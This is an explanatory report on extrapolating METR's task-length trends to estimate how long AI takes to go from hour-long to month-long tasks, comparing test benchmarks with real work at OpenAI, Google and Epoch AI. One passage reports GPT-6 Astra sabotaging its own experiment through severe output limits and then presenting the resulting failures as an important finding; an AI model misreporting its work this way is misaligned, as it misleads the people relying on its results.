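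The best reply is that human hours matter in practice whether or not they measure capability evenly. Eight hours of work is twice as much as four, and employers pay for it by the hour. A manager who can give an AI day-long tasks instead of half-day ones benefits, however much the AI's underlying ability has changed.

That reply justifies saying that the length of software tasks AI can finish has grown exponentially, but not that AI's ability has. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability from its successes and failures without converting the result back into hours. After rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. The same results can therefore appear as exponential growth in hours or roughly steady growth in ability. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in hours.

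Task length is a poorer guide to AI progress for tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, a range where difficulty for AI hardly rises. It can be poorer still outside software. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried the method on video understanding, the time a task took people had little relation to whether AI succeeded.

The argument about units doesn't affect transition times that we have already observed. AI first finished hour-long tasks on the same date whether the chart shows hours, their logarithms or some other score that puts the models in the same order. The argument matters for predictions, because extending the trend assumes that future doublings of task length will be about as hard for AI as past ones. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume this beyond 30 hours. Horizons could grow sharply after a modest improvement in the models if difficulty rises slowly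 there, or stall while the models keep improving if it rises steeply.

### What the November 2026 tasks fix

METR's November update addresses the most immediate problem, the shortage of long tasks, so researchers can see where models such as GPT-6 Astra start to fail. Its tasks are also more open-ended, which makes the results depend less on tidy problems that can be scored automatically. Newsroom America reports that in one exercise, METR's researchers judged tests that AI models had designed. Human judges may be harder to fool than a scoring program, but they are slower and can disagree.

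The human completion times are still a weakness because most of those for the new tasks are estimates. If METR had overestimated the times for the new long tasks by a factor of two, a measured horizon of 40 hours would really be 20 hours. At the current doubling time, AI would be 3.6 months behind where it appears to be. The error would also make recent growth look faster than it was, because the earlier horizons depended more on tasks that METR had timed people doing.

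Longer tasks don't make the units equal either. METR would still have to check whether going from 30 hours to 60 is as hard for AI as going from 15 to 30, and Nguyen and Fithian's method is one way to do this. The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' update describes AI capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

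## How does the trend yield an estimate of two to three years?

If the length of task AI can finish keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time between any two lengths is the number of doublings that separate them, multiplied by the time each doubling takes:

transition time = log₂(advanced length ÷ simple length) × doubling time

The base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings. Going from one hour to eight takes three doublings (1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8), and log₂ 8 is 3.

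The simple threshold is a one-hour task and the advanced threshold is a task that takes a working month, counted as 167 hours, both at 50% success. Going from one hour to 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. How long that takes depends on which of METR's doubling times applies.

| Doubling time | Models covered | One hour to one working month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 4.3 years |
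| 131 days | Since 2023 | 2.6 years |
| 3.6 months | Recent frontier models | 2.2 years |

The estimate of two to three years comes from the two more recent rates. METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the 131-day figure, which corresponds to 2.2 to 3.3 years. The corrections ErnestScribbler tried for uncertain human times would change the 2.6-year estimate by about three months at most.

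Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold each year, so a 167-fold increase takes slightly more than two years.

The estimate depends heavily on the period used to measure the trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These rates give 4.3, 3.7 and 2.7 years for the same transition, so two people reading the same chart in August 2025 could have disagreed by about a year and a half.

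### Changing the thresholds

The formula depends only on the ratio between the two lengths. The table shows how the estimate changes with the choice of thresholds. Every row except the last uses a 50% success rate.

| From | To | Doublings | Years at 7 months | Years at 131 days | Years at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Working week (40 hours) | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 8 hours | Working month | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
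| 1 hour | Working month | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 minute | Working month | 13.3 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 1 hour | Working year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 1 minute | Working year | 16.9 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| 1 hour | Working month, at 80% success | 10.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 |

At recent rates the results range from 1.3 to 6.1 years, so "two to three years" applies to one particular pair of thresholds. Starting from a one-minute task instead of a one-hour task adds 5.9 doublings, nearly as many as it takes to get from an hour to a month. A one-minute lookup and a one-hour script both sound simple, but the choice between them changes the estimate by about two years.

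Smaller mistakes about a project's length change the estimate only slightly. If a project that everyone calls a month's work really takes two months, the transition needs one more doubling, which adds about four months.

That is useful because METR times newcomers, who might need two months for work that an employee who knows the project well does in one. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its regular staff, a gap that would add 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, but those were short jobs, on which a newcomer can easily spend most of the time learning how the code works. On a month-long project that learning happens once, so the multiple should be much smaller.

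#### Asking for 80% success

Suppose the transition starts when AI succeeds half the time on simple tasks and ends when it succeeds at a higher rate, q, on advanced ones. METR's success curve then gives

extra doublings = log₂(q ÷ (1 − q)) ÷ β

where β is the steepness of the curve. For 80% success the top of the fraction is exactly 2, and for 90% it is about 3.2.

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 12 hours at 50% success and, by implication, just over one hour at 80%. This tenfold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.6. Requiring 80% success at the end, rather than 50%, therefore adds 3.3 doublings, or 12 to 14 months at recent rates. Requiring 90% would add about 5.3 doublings, or 19 to 23 months, though the curve is less reliable at that success rate.

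The extra year may be an overestimate. Without Opus 4.6's odd failures on very short tasks, the gap between its two horizons shrinks to at most 4.5-fold, which adds only eight or nine months. METR also found that curves with the same steepness for every model predicted unseen results better than curves with a separate steepness for each. If the steepness is the same for all models, the unusually wide gap for Opus 4.6 is mostly noise.

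People who want 80% reliability at both ends can ignore all this, provided the gap between the two horizons stays the same.

### Checking the formula against the past

Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled 6.5 times in 32 months. The same growth would take 28 months if the horizon doubled every 131 days, and 46 months if it doubled every seven months.

The four-month error is small, as expected, because METR fitted the 131-day line to these same models. In March 2026, METR made a statistical correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If Opus 4.5's horizon is reduced by 20%, the number of doublings falls to 6.2 and the formula gives 27 months.

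Predictions made in advance are a better test. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour. The seven-month doubling time that METR published the following month implied that AI would reach a 40-hour working week after 37 months, in March 2028. GPT-6 Astra reached about that length in September 2026, after 19 months. The predicted interval was almost twice the actual one because growth was much faster than the long-run average.

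AI has already covered 5.3 of the 7.4 doublings between hour-long and month-long tasks. The remaining 2.1 would take seven months at the latest rate and 14 at the old one, so AI would first handle month-long tasks between spring and late 2027. The whole transition from hour-long tasks would take 26 to 33 months.

At 50% success on METR's tasks, the two-to-three-year figure no longer depends much on the future growth rate, since even a return to seven-month doublings would leave it under three years. The figure does depend on METR's estimates of how long its longest tasks take people. If GPT-6 Astra's real horizon is 20 hours rather than 40, the transition would take 30 to 40 months.

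At 80% success there is much further to go, because that horizon reached an hour only in February 2026.

### A second route through benchmark scores

The same doubling times imply how quickly scores should rise on an ordinary benchmark. A benchmark contains tasks of many lengths, and a model's score rises as its horizon exceeds the length of more of them.

Suppose the task lengths are lognormally distributed, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that the standard deviation of this curve is two doublings. About two-thirds of the tasks are then within a factor of four of the median length. If the median is one hour, 10% of the tasks take less than about 10 minutes and another 10% take more than about six hours.

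Now assume that AI solves every task shorter than its horizon and no task longer than it. It scores 10% when its horizon is 10 minutes and 90% when its horizon is about six hours. In general, the number of doublings between two scores is

(z₂ − z₁) × standard deviation

where z is the position of a score on the bell curve, −1.28 for 10% and +1.28 for 90%. This comes to 2.56 × 2, or 5.1 doublings. They would take 18 months at the latest rate, 22 months at the 131-day rate and 36 months at the seven-month rate.

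The median task length cancels out, so scores on a benchmark of ten-hour tasks would start to rise later than scores on one of ten-minute tasks, but would take just as long to go from 10% to 90%. This may partly explain why tests of very different difficulty have so often gone from low scores to high ones in one to three years.

The assumption that AI solves everything below its horizon is a drastic simplification. On METR's curve, success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so scores start rising earlier and finish rising later. Replacing the sharp cut-off with GPT-5's curve increases the 5.1 doublings to about 9.4, which would take 34 to 40 months at recent rates.

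SWE-bench Verified allows a rough comparison of the two versions. Developers' ratings of its 500 issues imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 doublings. The top score on the benchmark rose from 33% to 81% in 15 months. The version with the sharp cut-off predicts 1.9 doublings for that rise, or seven to eight months at recent rates. The version with GPT-5's curve predicts about 4.3 doublings, or 15 to 19 months, which is much closer to the actual time. Leaked tasks and faulty checks distorted the scores, so the agreement could be partly luck.

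In the more realistic version, AI would take about three years to go from 10% to 90% on a benchmark with a wide spread of task lengths. This roughly agrees with the first route, but it isn't independent evidence because both rely on METR's doubling times.

### Who has published such extrapolations

Most published extrapolations give a date for reaching the advanced threshold, and readers must work out the interval from it. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues wrote that, if their results carried over to real software work, AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Their threshold was 167 hours at 50% success. They measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at about 50 minutes. Reaching the threshold from there would take 7.6 doublings, or about four and a half years at seven months each.

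A few weeks later, after METR's first tests of o3, Thomas Kwa guessed that the doubling time would be three to four months for well-defined tasks that companies can use in reinforcement learning, and seven months for more realistic work. By the formula, going from an hour to a month would take 1.8 to 2.5 years on the well-defined tasks and 4.3 years on the more realistic work.

The most explicit recent extrapolation is *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. According to the article, the best models in September 2026 could complete three-hour tasks with an 80% success rate. It extends the trend since 2024 and projects the same success rate on roughly month-long tasks in 2028 and on multi-year tasks one or two years later.

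These dates are easy to reproduce. Going from three hours to 167, or one working month, takes 5.8 doublings. 80,000 Hours gives a doubling time of four months for the period since 2024, so the horizon would reach a month in August 2028. Two working years are 24 times as long, which adds 4.6 doublings, or another year and a half. The 80% horizon first reached an hour in February 2026, so the transition from an hour to a month would take about two and a half years.

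The starting figure of three hours is approximate. Elsewhere in the same article, 80,000 Hours describes the 80% horizon in September 2026 as "a couple of hours". Starting from two hours would delay month-long tasks by a little over two months, but they would still arrive in 2028. A return to seven-month doublings would delay them much more. AI would then reach month-long tasks at 80% success in early 2030, and the transition from hour-long to month-long tasks would take four years.

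80,000 Hours expects the main causes of recent progress, including larger training runs and more reinforcement learning, to continue until at least 2028. It expects shortages of chips and other inputs to slow growth around 2030 unless AI itself speeds up the research. The trend reaches the month-long threshold while these inputs are still expected to grow, but it reaches the multi-year threshold close to the expected slowdown, so the multi-year extrapolation is much less secure.

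Some well-known statements use similar numbers for a different quantity. 80,000 Hours quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as expecting "powerful capabilities" within two to three years of January 2025. This is a forecast of an arrival date, not a transition time, because Amodei was counting from the day of his remark and not from the date when AI met some simple threshold.

### What the arithmetic assumes

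The formula treats the doubling time as constant. The transition time is proportional to it, so if the doubling time halves, the transition time does too. There is already evidence of a change at one company. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that AI capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months.

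The formula also treats every doubling as equally hard, which Nguyen and Fithian question for tasks longer than 30 hours. Of the 7.4 doublings between an hour and a month, 2.5 are above 30 hours. If the transition ends at a working year, more than half of the doublings are above 30 hours. If tasks become steeply harder for AI beyond that length, the last third of the doublings to a month could take longer than the first two-thirds.

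The horizon also rises in jumps as new models are released, while the formula describes a smooth line. It more than doubled in the two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The first model to pass a threshold can therefore appear a few months before or after the date the trend gives, which can shift both the start and the end of the transition.

The estimate also assumes similar budgets at both thresholds, relative to what a person would charge for the same work. A model given more computing time can often solve harder problems, so the date at which AI first meets a threshold depends on how much someone is willing to spend. 80,000 Hours estimates that paying 100,000 times as much can buy capabilities that would otherwise be two years away. Dating the simple threshold from ordinary use and the advanced one from an attempt with a very large budget could therefore make a two-year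 transition seem to take almost no time.

Finally, both thresholds have to refer to the same kind of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures from real work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so dating the one-hour threshold from a test and the one-month threshold from real work would add at least 18 months to the estimate.

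Part of this gap probably comes from how Naam's comparison estimates the test horizons. It converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into task lengths, which gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. 80,000 Hours gives three hours for the same month. Naam's ratios imply that OpenAI's own figure was about 12 minutes. If three hours is right, the gap shrinks from 133-fold to about 15-fold, which is still almost four doublings, or 14 months at the latest rate.

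A constant gap would cancel out if both thresholds were measured in real work, just as a constant error in METR's human times does. But Naam reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If that continues, the doubling time for real work is longer than 3.6 months, which lengthens every transition time calculated from it.

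## Does progress on test tasks carry over to other fields and real jobs?

The estimate of two to three years comes from software tasks that a program can score. As Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out, many people who share METR's chart online go further and imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That would follow only if AI improved at a similar pace in other fields and handled the messy work of real jobs about as well as it handles test tasks.

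### Growth in other fields

In July 2025 METR applied its method to nine benchmarks from fields such as science, mathematics, computer use and self-driving. It found exponential trends similar to the one in software. The median doubling time was about four months, but doubling times varied widely, which makes a large difference to how long AI would take to move from hour-long to month-long tasks.

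| Doubling time | One hour to one working month |
|---|---|
| 2.5 months (fastest) | 1.5 years |
| 4 months (median) | 2.5 years |
| 17 months (slowest) | 10.5 years |

Progress was slowest in self-driving, which suggests that AI may also be slow to master other physical work, though one field is weak evidence. A developer can let a model attempt a programming problem thousands of times overnight at little risk, but practice on real roads is slow and mistakes can kill people.

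The levels differed even more than the growth rates. When AI had to operate a computer through its screen, by clicking and typing, its time horizon was roughly 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and mathematics, but it was growing about as fast. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. If it stays two years behind, AI will reach both the simple and the advanced thresholds two years later in computer use than in software, and the transition between them will take the same time.

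More recent tests show how much a single model's ability can vary by field. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by field. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, using a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they call it bad at software engineering. They left out fields such as government and real estate because they wanted to measure AI where they expect it to matter most. That makes sense for comparing the best models, but it makes a high score weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

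Neither result gives a growth rate. Researchers can measure one only by running the same test on several generations of models, which they have done in few fields outside programming and mathematics.

### Tasks that need judgement

Every field has some work that is hard to score. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a research question was worth asking. METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, therefore included tasks that depend on judgement, chosen because they matter for automating AI research.

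In one of these tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. By then the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about a working week.

However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar is presumably a minimum standard, which would explain how a model could be above it without producing a design that METR would use.

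Going from clearly inadequate to borderline in a year isn't obviously slow, but two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. An expert has to read each attempt, so METR can't collect thousands of results as it does for software. Experts also disagree, which makes small improvements hard to detect.

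#### Why training favours work that is easy to check

The shortage of good scores also affects how models learn, because reinforcement learning works best with a fast, cheap and accurate score. In programming, AI developers can run the model's code against a set of checks. In mathematics, they can compare the final answer with a known one or have a program check each step of a proof.

A company that wants to train a model to choose research directions may have to wait months to find out whether a choice was good, and the result also depends on luck, who did the work and how much computing power they had. The company could ask experts to rate the choices immediately, but that is expensive, and the model might learn to write proposals that impress experts rather than ones that work.

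Some evidence suggests that this difference affects the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked at four measures of capability and found strong evidence of a recent speed-up in three, all of which focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, tests whether models can write working machine-learning code in only five attempts and without outside tools. It complicates the explanation because a program can score the results, yet steady linear progress fitted them best. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on work under such tight limits, though it had only about a year of earlier data with which to detect a change. If that is right, models improve quickly at an easily checked task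 only when developers also train them for it.

Nobody knows how much the skills learned on checkable tasks help elsewhere. A model that has learned to plan and to notice its own mistakes while programming might do both when drafting a contract. If so, AI would keep improving at judgement-heavy work as it improves at software, though with a lag. If not, progress on that work would depend on slower sources of improvement, and moving from simple to advanced capability could take much longer than two to three years.

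### Research tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct way to see how well AI does real work is to look at the tasks employees give it. OpenAI did this for its own researchers in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. So that milestone doesn't require the AI to finish such tasks alone.

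OpenAI's follow-up report in November, subtitled "The jagged frontier", gave success rates without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures are enough for a rough estimate of a time horizon in real work. We can represent each range by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter range and 5.7 hours for the longer. When the task length doubled, the odds of success fell by a factor of 2 in March and about 1.6 in October. If the same factor applies to every doubling, as METR's curve assumes, we can work out the task length for any success rate.

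| Success rate | Task length, March | Task length, October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1 hour 34 minutes | 5 hours 39 minutes | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5.0 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 35% row stays close to the data, and its doubling time is almost the same as METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. At 50%, real-work horizons grew somewhat more slowly than test horizons. The 80% row shows hardly any growth, but it extrapolates to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the data, so a small error in either success rate would change it a lot. If the 80% row is even roughly right, OpenAI's agents have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones.

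#### Differences between types of task

Average success rates hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI estimated that, from August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes agents as failing the other 75% of those coding tasks. That overstates the failures, because the 75% would include any task that the agent finished after one correction from a researcher. Some interventions may not have been necessary, for example if the researcher spoke up because they had changed their mind about what they wanted.

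#### Staff change what they delegate

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure capability alone. Such a change could have made the rise larger or smaller. For example, with the two success rates above, if monitoring grew from 20% to 60% of tasks and coding made up the rest, the average would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI did find that agents' monitoring work increased notably between January and August.

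On the other hand, people who trust a tool give it harder jobs. OpenAI also found that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since a three-hour task can be routine or very difficult. If a researcher who delegated only routine three-hour tasks starts delegating difficult ones too, the measured success rate would fall even though the researcher is getting more out of the agents.

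Researchers also used far more computing. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Some of the improvement since March may reflect more expensive models and heavier use of them.

Agents seem to help a lot despite their failures. OpenAI reports that fewer staff now attend its sessions for help with technical problems, and that one team has stopped holding them. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. Answers to hypothetical questions aren't very reliable, but this one is hard to reconcile with the idea that a 46% success rate makes agents nearly useless. Agents that often fail can still be useful because checking a failed attempt can take much less work than doing the task.

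Google published comparable data in the model card, or technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam used this data to estimate an 80% horizon for work inside Google. Naam's ratios imply a horizon of about nine minutes, compared with 12 minutes for OpenAI.

### Would an employer accept the work?

An AI model can finish a task without meeting the standard a job requires. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. They graded the results on the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

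However, Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of this work. If a task has ten criteria and the model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% per criterion, it would do so 60% of the time. AI work can therefore improve for years while people still have to check and repair nearly all of it, and then much of it can become good enough to use as it is within a short time.

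Real criteria aren't independent, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models met the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the output length of the models it was testing so severely that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who made that mistake would have produced a worthless result, even with good code and a clear report. So the last third of the criteria may take much longer to meet than the first two-thirds.

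A similar trial with newer models had the same outcome. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for employees, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's capabilities index.

These trials make AI look slightly less capable than it is, because Epoch AI removes tasks that AI has mastered. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and now partly automates that step in its daily work. A score that covers only the remaining tasks can stay well below 100% while AI takes over more of the job. To measure the transition, we would also need to count the tasks that Epoch AI has stopped giving to people.

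#### Code that maintainers would merge

In a software project, the maintainer, who is responsible for the code, decides whether a proposed change is good enough to merge. A change can pass every automatic check and still be too messy or too narrow to accept. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

METR (2026) also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had already optimised the program heavily when METR started six expensive agent runs from the record set in March 2026, a training time of 85.56 seconds. METR compared the agents' progress with the cost of human progress. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour.

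GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. METR thinks the maintainer would merge only about 70% of the best models' contributions, even though the contest has a single, easily measured goal. The share merged would presumably be lower in a project with many competing goals.

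METR used the results to calculate an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person would achieve the same improvement as the agent. The agent is better value only below that budget. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which buys 20 hours of human labour at the $150 an hour METR assumes. This is roughly in line with the time horizons METR found on its test tasks for the best models of spring 2026, so in this case the agents don't seem to have done much worse on real optimisation than on tests. The comparison is loose, because the agents spent most of their budget on computing for experiments.

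The agents did well at first and then ran out of ideas. METR compares this to picking apples: an agent that can reach only the low branches will pick those apples faster than a person, but more attempts won't help it reach the high ones. If advanced work consists mainly of problems beyond the agents' reach, the transition to advanced capability will require better models, not just more attempts and bigger budgets.

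### Naam's case against the task-length charts

Naam argues from the workplace data that the best-known charts of AI progress are wrong. Naam estimates test horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and compares them with the horizons inside OpenAI and Google, all at an 80% success rate.

| Source of the higher estimate | Compared with OpenAI's own work | Compared with Google's own work |
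|---|---|---|
| Test horizon for the same models | 33 times | 41 times |
| Test horizon for the best model on 1 September 2026 | 133 times | 177 times |
| *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress | 111 times | 114 times |

Naam blames the way researchers build benchmarks. They need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, so they choose clear-cut problems and leave out the messiness of real work. Naam also reports that between June and October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. On this view, the charts overstate both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving.

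Naam responds to three criticisms of this comparison: that the index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks may be impossible.

#### The choice of index

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't measure task length. To convert a score into hours, you have to assume how the two are related, and that relationship is least certain for the best models.

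The index also combines different skills. GPT-6 Astra's overall score is two points higher than its software engineering score, partly because of its results in mathematics. Estimates based on the overall score will therefore tend to overstate the length of software tasks the model can do, and much of the work inside an AI company is software. This is a good reason to distrust the exact multiples, but even 80,000 Hours' much lower estimate of the best model's horizon would leave a 15-fold gap between that horizon and OpenAI's work.

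#### One company being ahead

Naam has little data from Anthropic, which has published less about its internal use of AI than OpenAI has. If Anthropic's models are much better than its rivals', figures from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best AI can do at work.

That could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, which compare the best model anywhere with the models used at one company, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare each company's models with themselves. The larger gaps are about four times the smaller ones, a difference of two doublings, or seven months of progress at the latest rate. Even a large lead for Anthropic would therefore account for less than half of the total on a logarithmic scale.

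#### Impossible tasks

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified, and people have completed most of them. But nobody checks that the requests researchers type into a coding agent are clear and complete. Some will leave out an essential detail, refer to a file that the agent can't open or ask for a result that the data don't support. A good human employee would also fail at these, or would ask a question. If an agent asked a question and the researcher replied, that would count as an intervention.

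A small share of impossible tasks would greatly shorten the 80% horizon. If 10% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. The table shows how much this would shorten each horizon for a model with GPT-5's success curve.

| Share of impossible tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 times shorter | 1.3 times shorter |
| 15% | 5.5 times shorter | 1.5 times shorter |
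| 19% | 40 times shorter | 1.8 times shorter |
| 20% | Doesn't exist | 1.9 times shorter |

If just under a fifth of requests were impossible, that alone could produce Naam's 33-fold gap. It would also hold back growth in the 80% horizon, since better models couldn't complete those requests either. That could plausibly explain why OpenAI's 80% horizon hardly moved while its success rates on long tasks rose sharply.

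The gap between tests and work also appears at the 50% horizon. GPT-6 Astra's was about 40 hours on METR's tasks, while the rough calculation above gives OpenAI's agents 2 hours 13 minutes in October. Impossible tasks would explain far less than this 18-fold difference, so the criticism undermines Naam's use of the 80% horizon but doesn't remove the gap.

Another part of the gap may come from whose working time is estimated. METR times skilled newcomers, and its contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. OpenAI describes its estimates only as the time a human would take. If the classifier's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, two hours of that person's work could correspond to 10 hours or more for a newcomer. An 18-fold difference, the top of the contractors' range, would account for the whole 18-fold gap. That is unlikely, since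 the contractors' figures come from short jobs, but even a five-fold difference would shrink the gap to less than four-fold.

### A delay or a slower pace?

The transition time depends less on the size of the gap between tests and real work than on whether that gap is growing. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or five doublings, AI would reach each threshold 18 months later on real work than on the tests, and the time between the thresholds would still be 2.2 years.

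If AI improves more slowly at real work than at test tasks, the transition from simple to advanced capability takes longer. These are the times needed to progress from tasks of one hour to tasks of one working month at different rates of improvement.

| Doubling time in real work | Transition time |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months, the same as on tests | 2.2 years |
| 5.0 months, OpenAI's work at 50% success | 3.1 years |
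| 7.2 months, half the pace of tests | 4.4 years |
| 19 months, OpenAI's work at 80% success | Almost 12 years |

At 50% success, most of the gap between test tasks and OpenAI's work looks like a delay. In March 2026 the longest test horizon was about 12 hours, 14 times the horizon of roughly 51 minutes for OpenAI's work. By October the gap had widened only slightly, to 18-fold. It may really have widened more, because the 12-hour horizon belonged to an Anthropic model, while OpenAI's staff presumably used their own company's models, which may have been weaker at the time.

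Real work seems to be following the same path as the tests, with a delay of a little over a year. Test horizons reached an hour in February 2025, and OpenAI's agents would have reached an hour of real work some 14 months later, in about April 2026. The agents reached 2 hours 13 minutes in October 2026, 14 to 18 months after the tests did. This estimate of the delay depends on a line drawn through two success rates.

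Naam's evidence for slower growth covers only the four months from June to October. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow a little more than two-fold in that time, so Naam is trying to detect a difference of about one doubling. The data also reflect changes in what researchers delegate, which makes such a difference harder to interpret. A few more such reports, with the same method and a fixed mix of tasks, would settle much of the argument.

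At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's agents have a time horizon of only 12 to 16 minutes. They have yet to reach the threshold for simple capability in real work, which is an hour-long task, so by that standard the transition to month-long tasks hasn't started.

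## Will progress speed up, hold steady or slow down?

The estimate of 2.2 years from hour-long to month-long tasks assumes that time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. That growth has come from more computing power, better algorithms, more reinforcement learning and more running time per task. Each of these has limits, but AI has also started to speed up the research.

### What drives the trend

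#### Computing power

A bigger training run generally produces a better model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity the world adds for AI each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

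A single company can grow faster than this by taking a larger share of the chips or by using more of its own chips for one training run, but it can't keep doing either indefinitely.

#### Better algorithms

Better methods of designing and training models let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

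Researchers often multiply growth in training compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency and call the result "effective compute". If training compute grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms become six times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about two-thirds of that growth.

Algorithms may become harder to improve as researchers use up the easy ideas. Researchers also need computing power to test new ideas, so a shortage of chips would slow this kind of progress too.

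#### Reinforcement learning

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks. In 2024 they began to use far more reinforcement learning, which produced "reasoning models" that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI found that these models brought a one-off jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

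Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining results in OpenAI's own data, despite being almost three years apart. This suggests that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the training done after pretraining.

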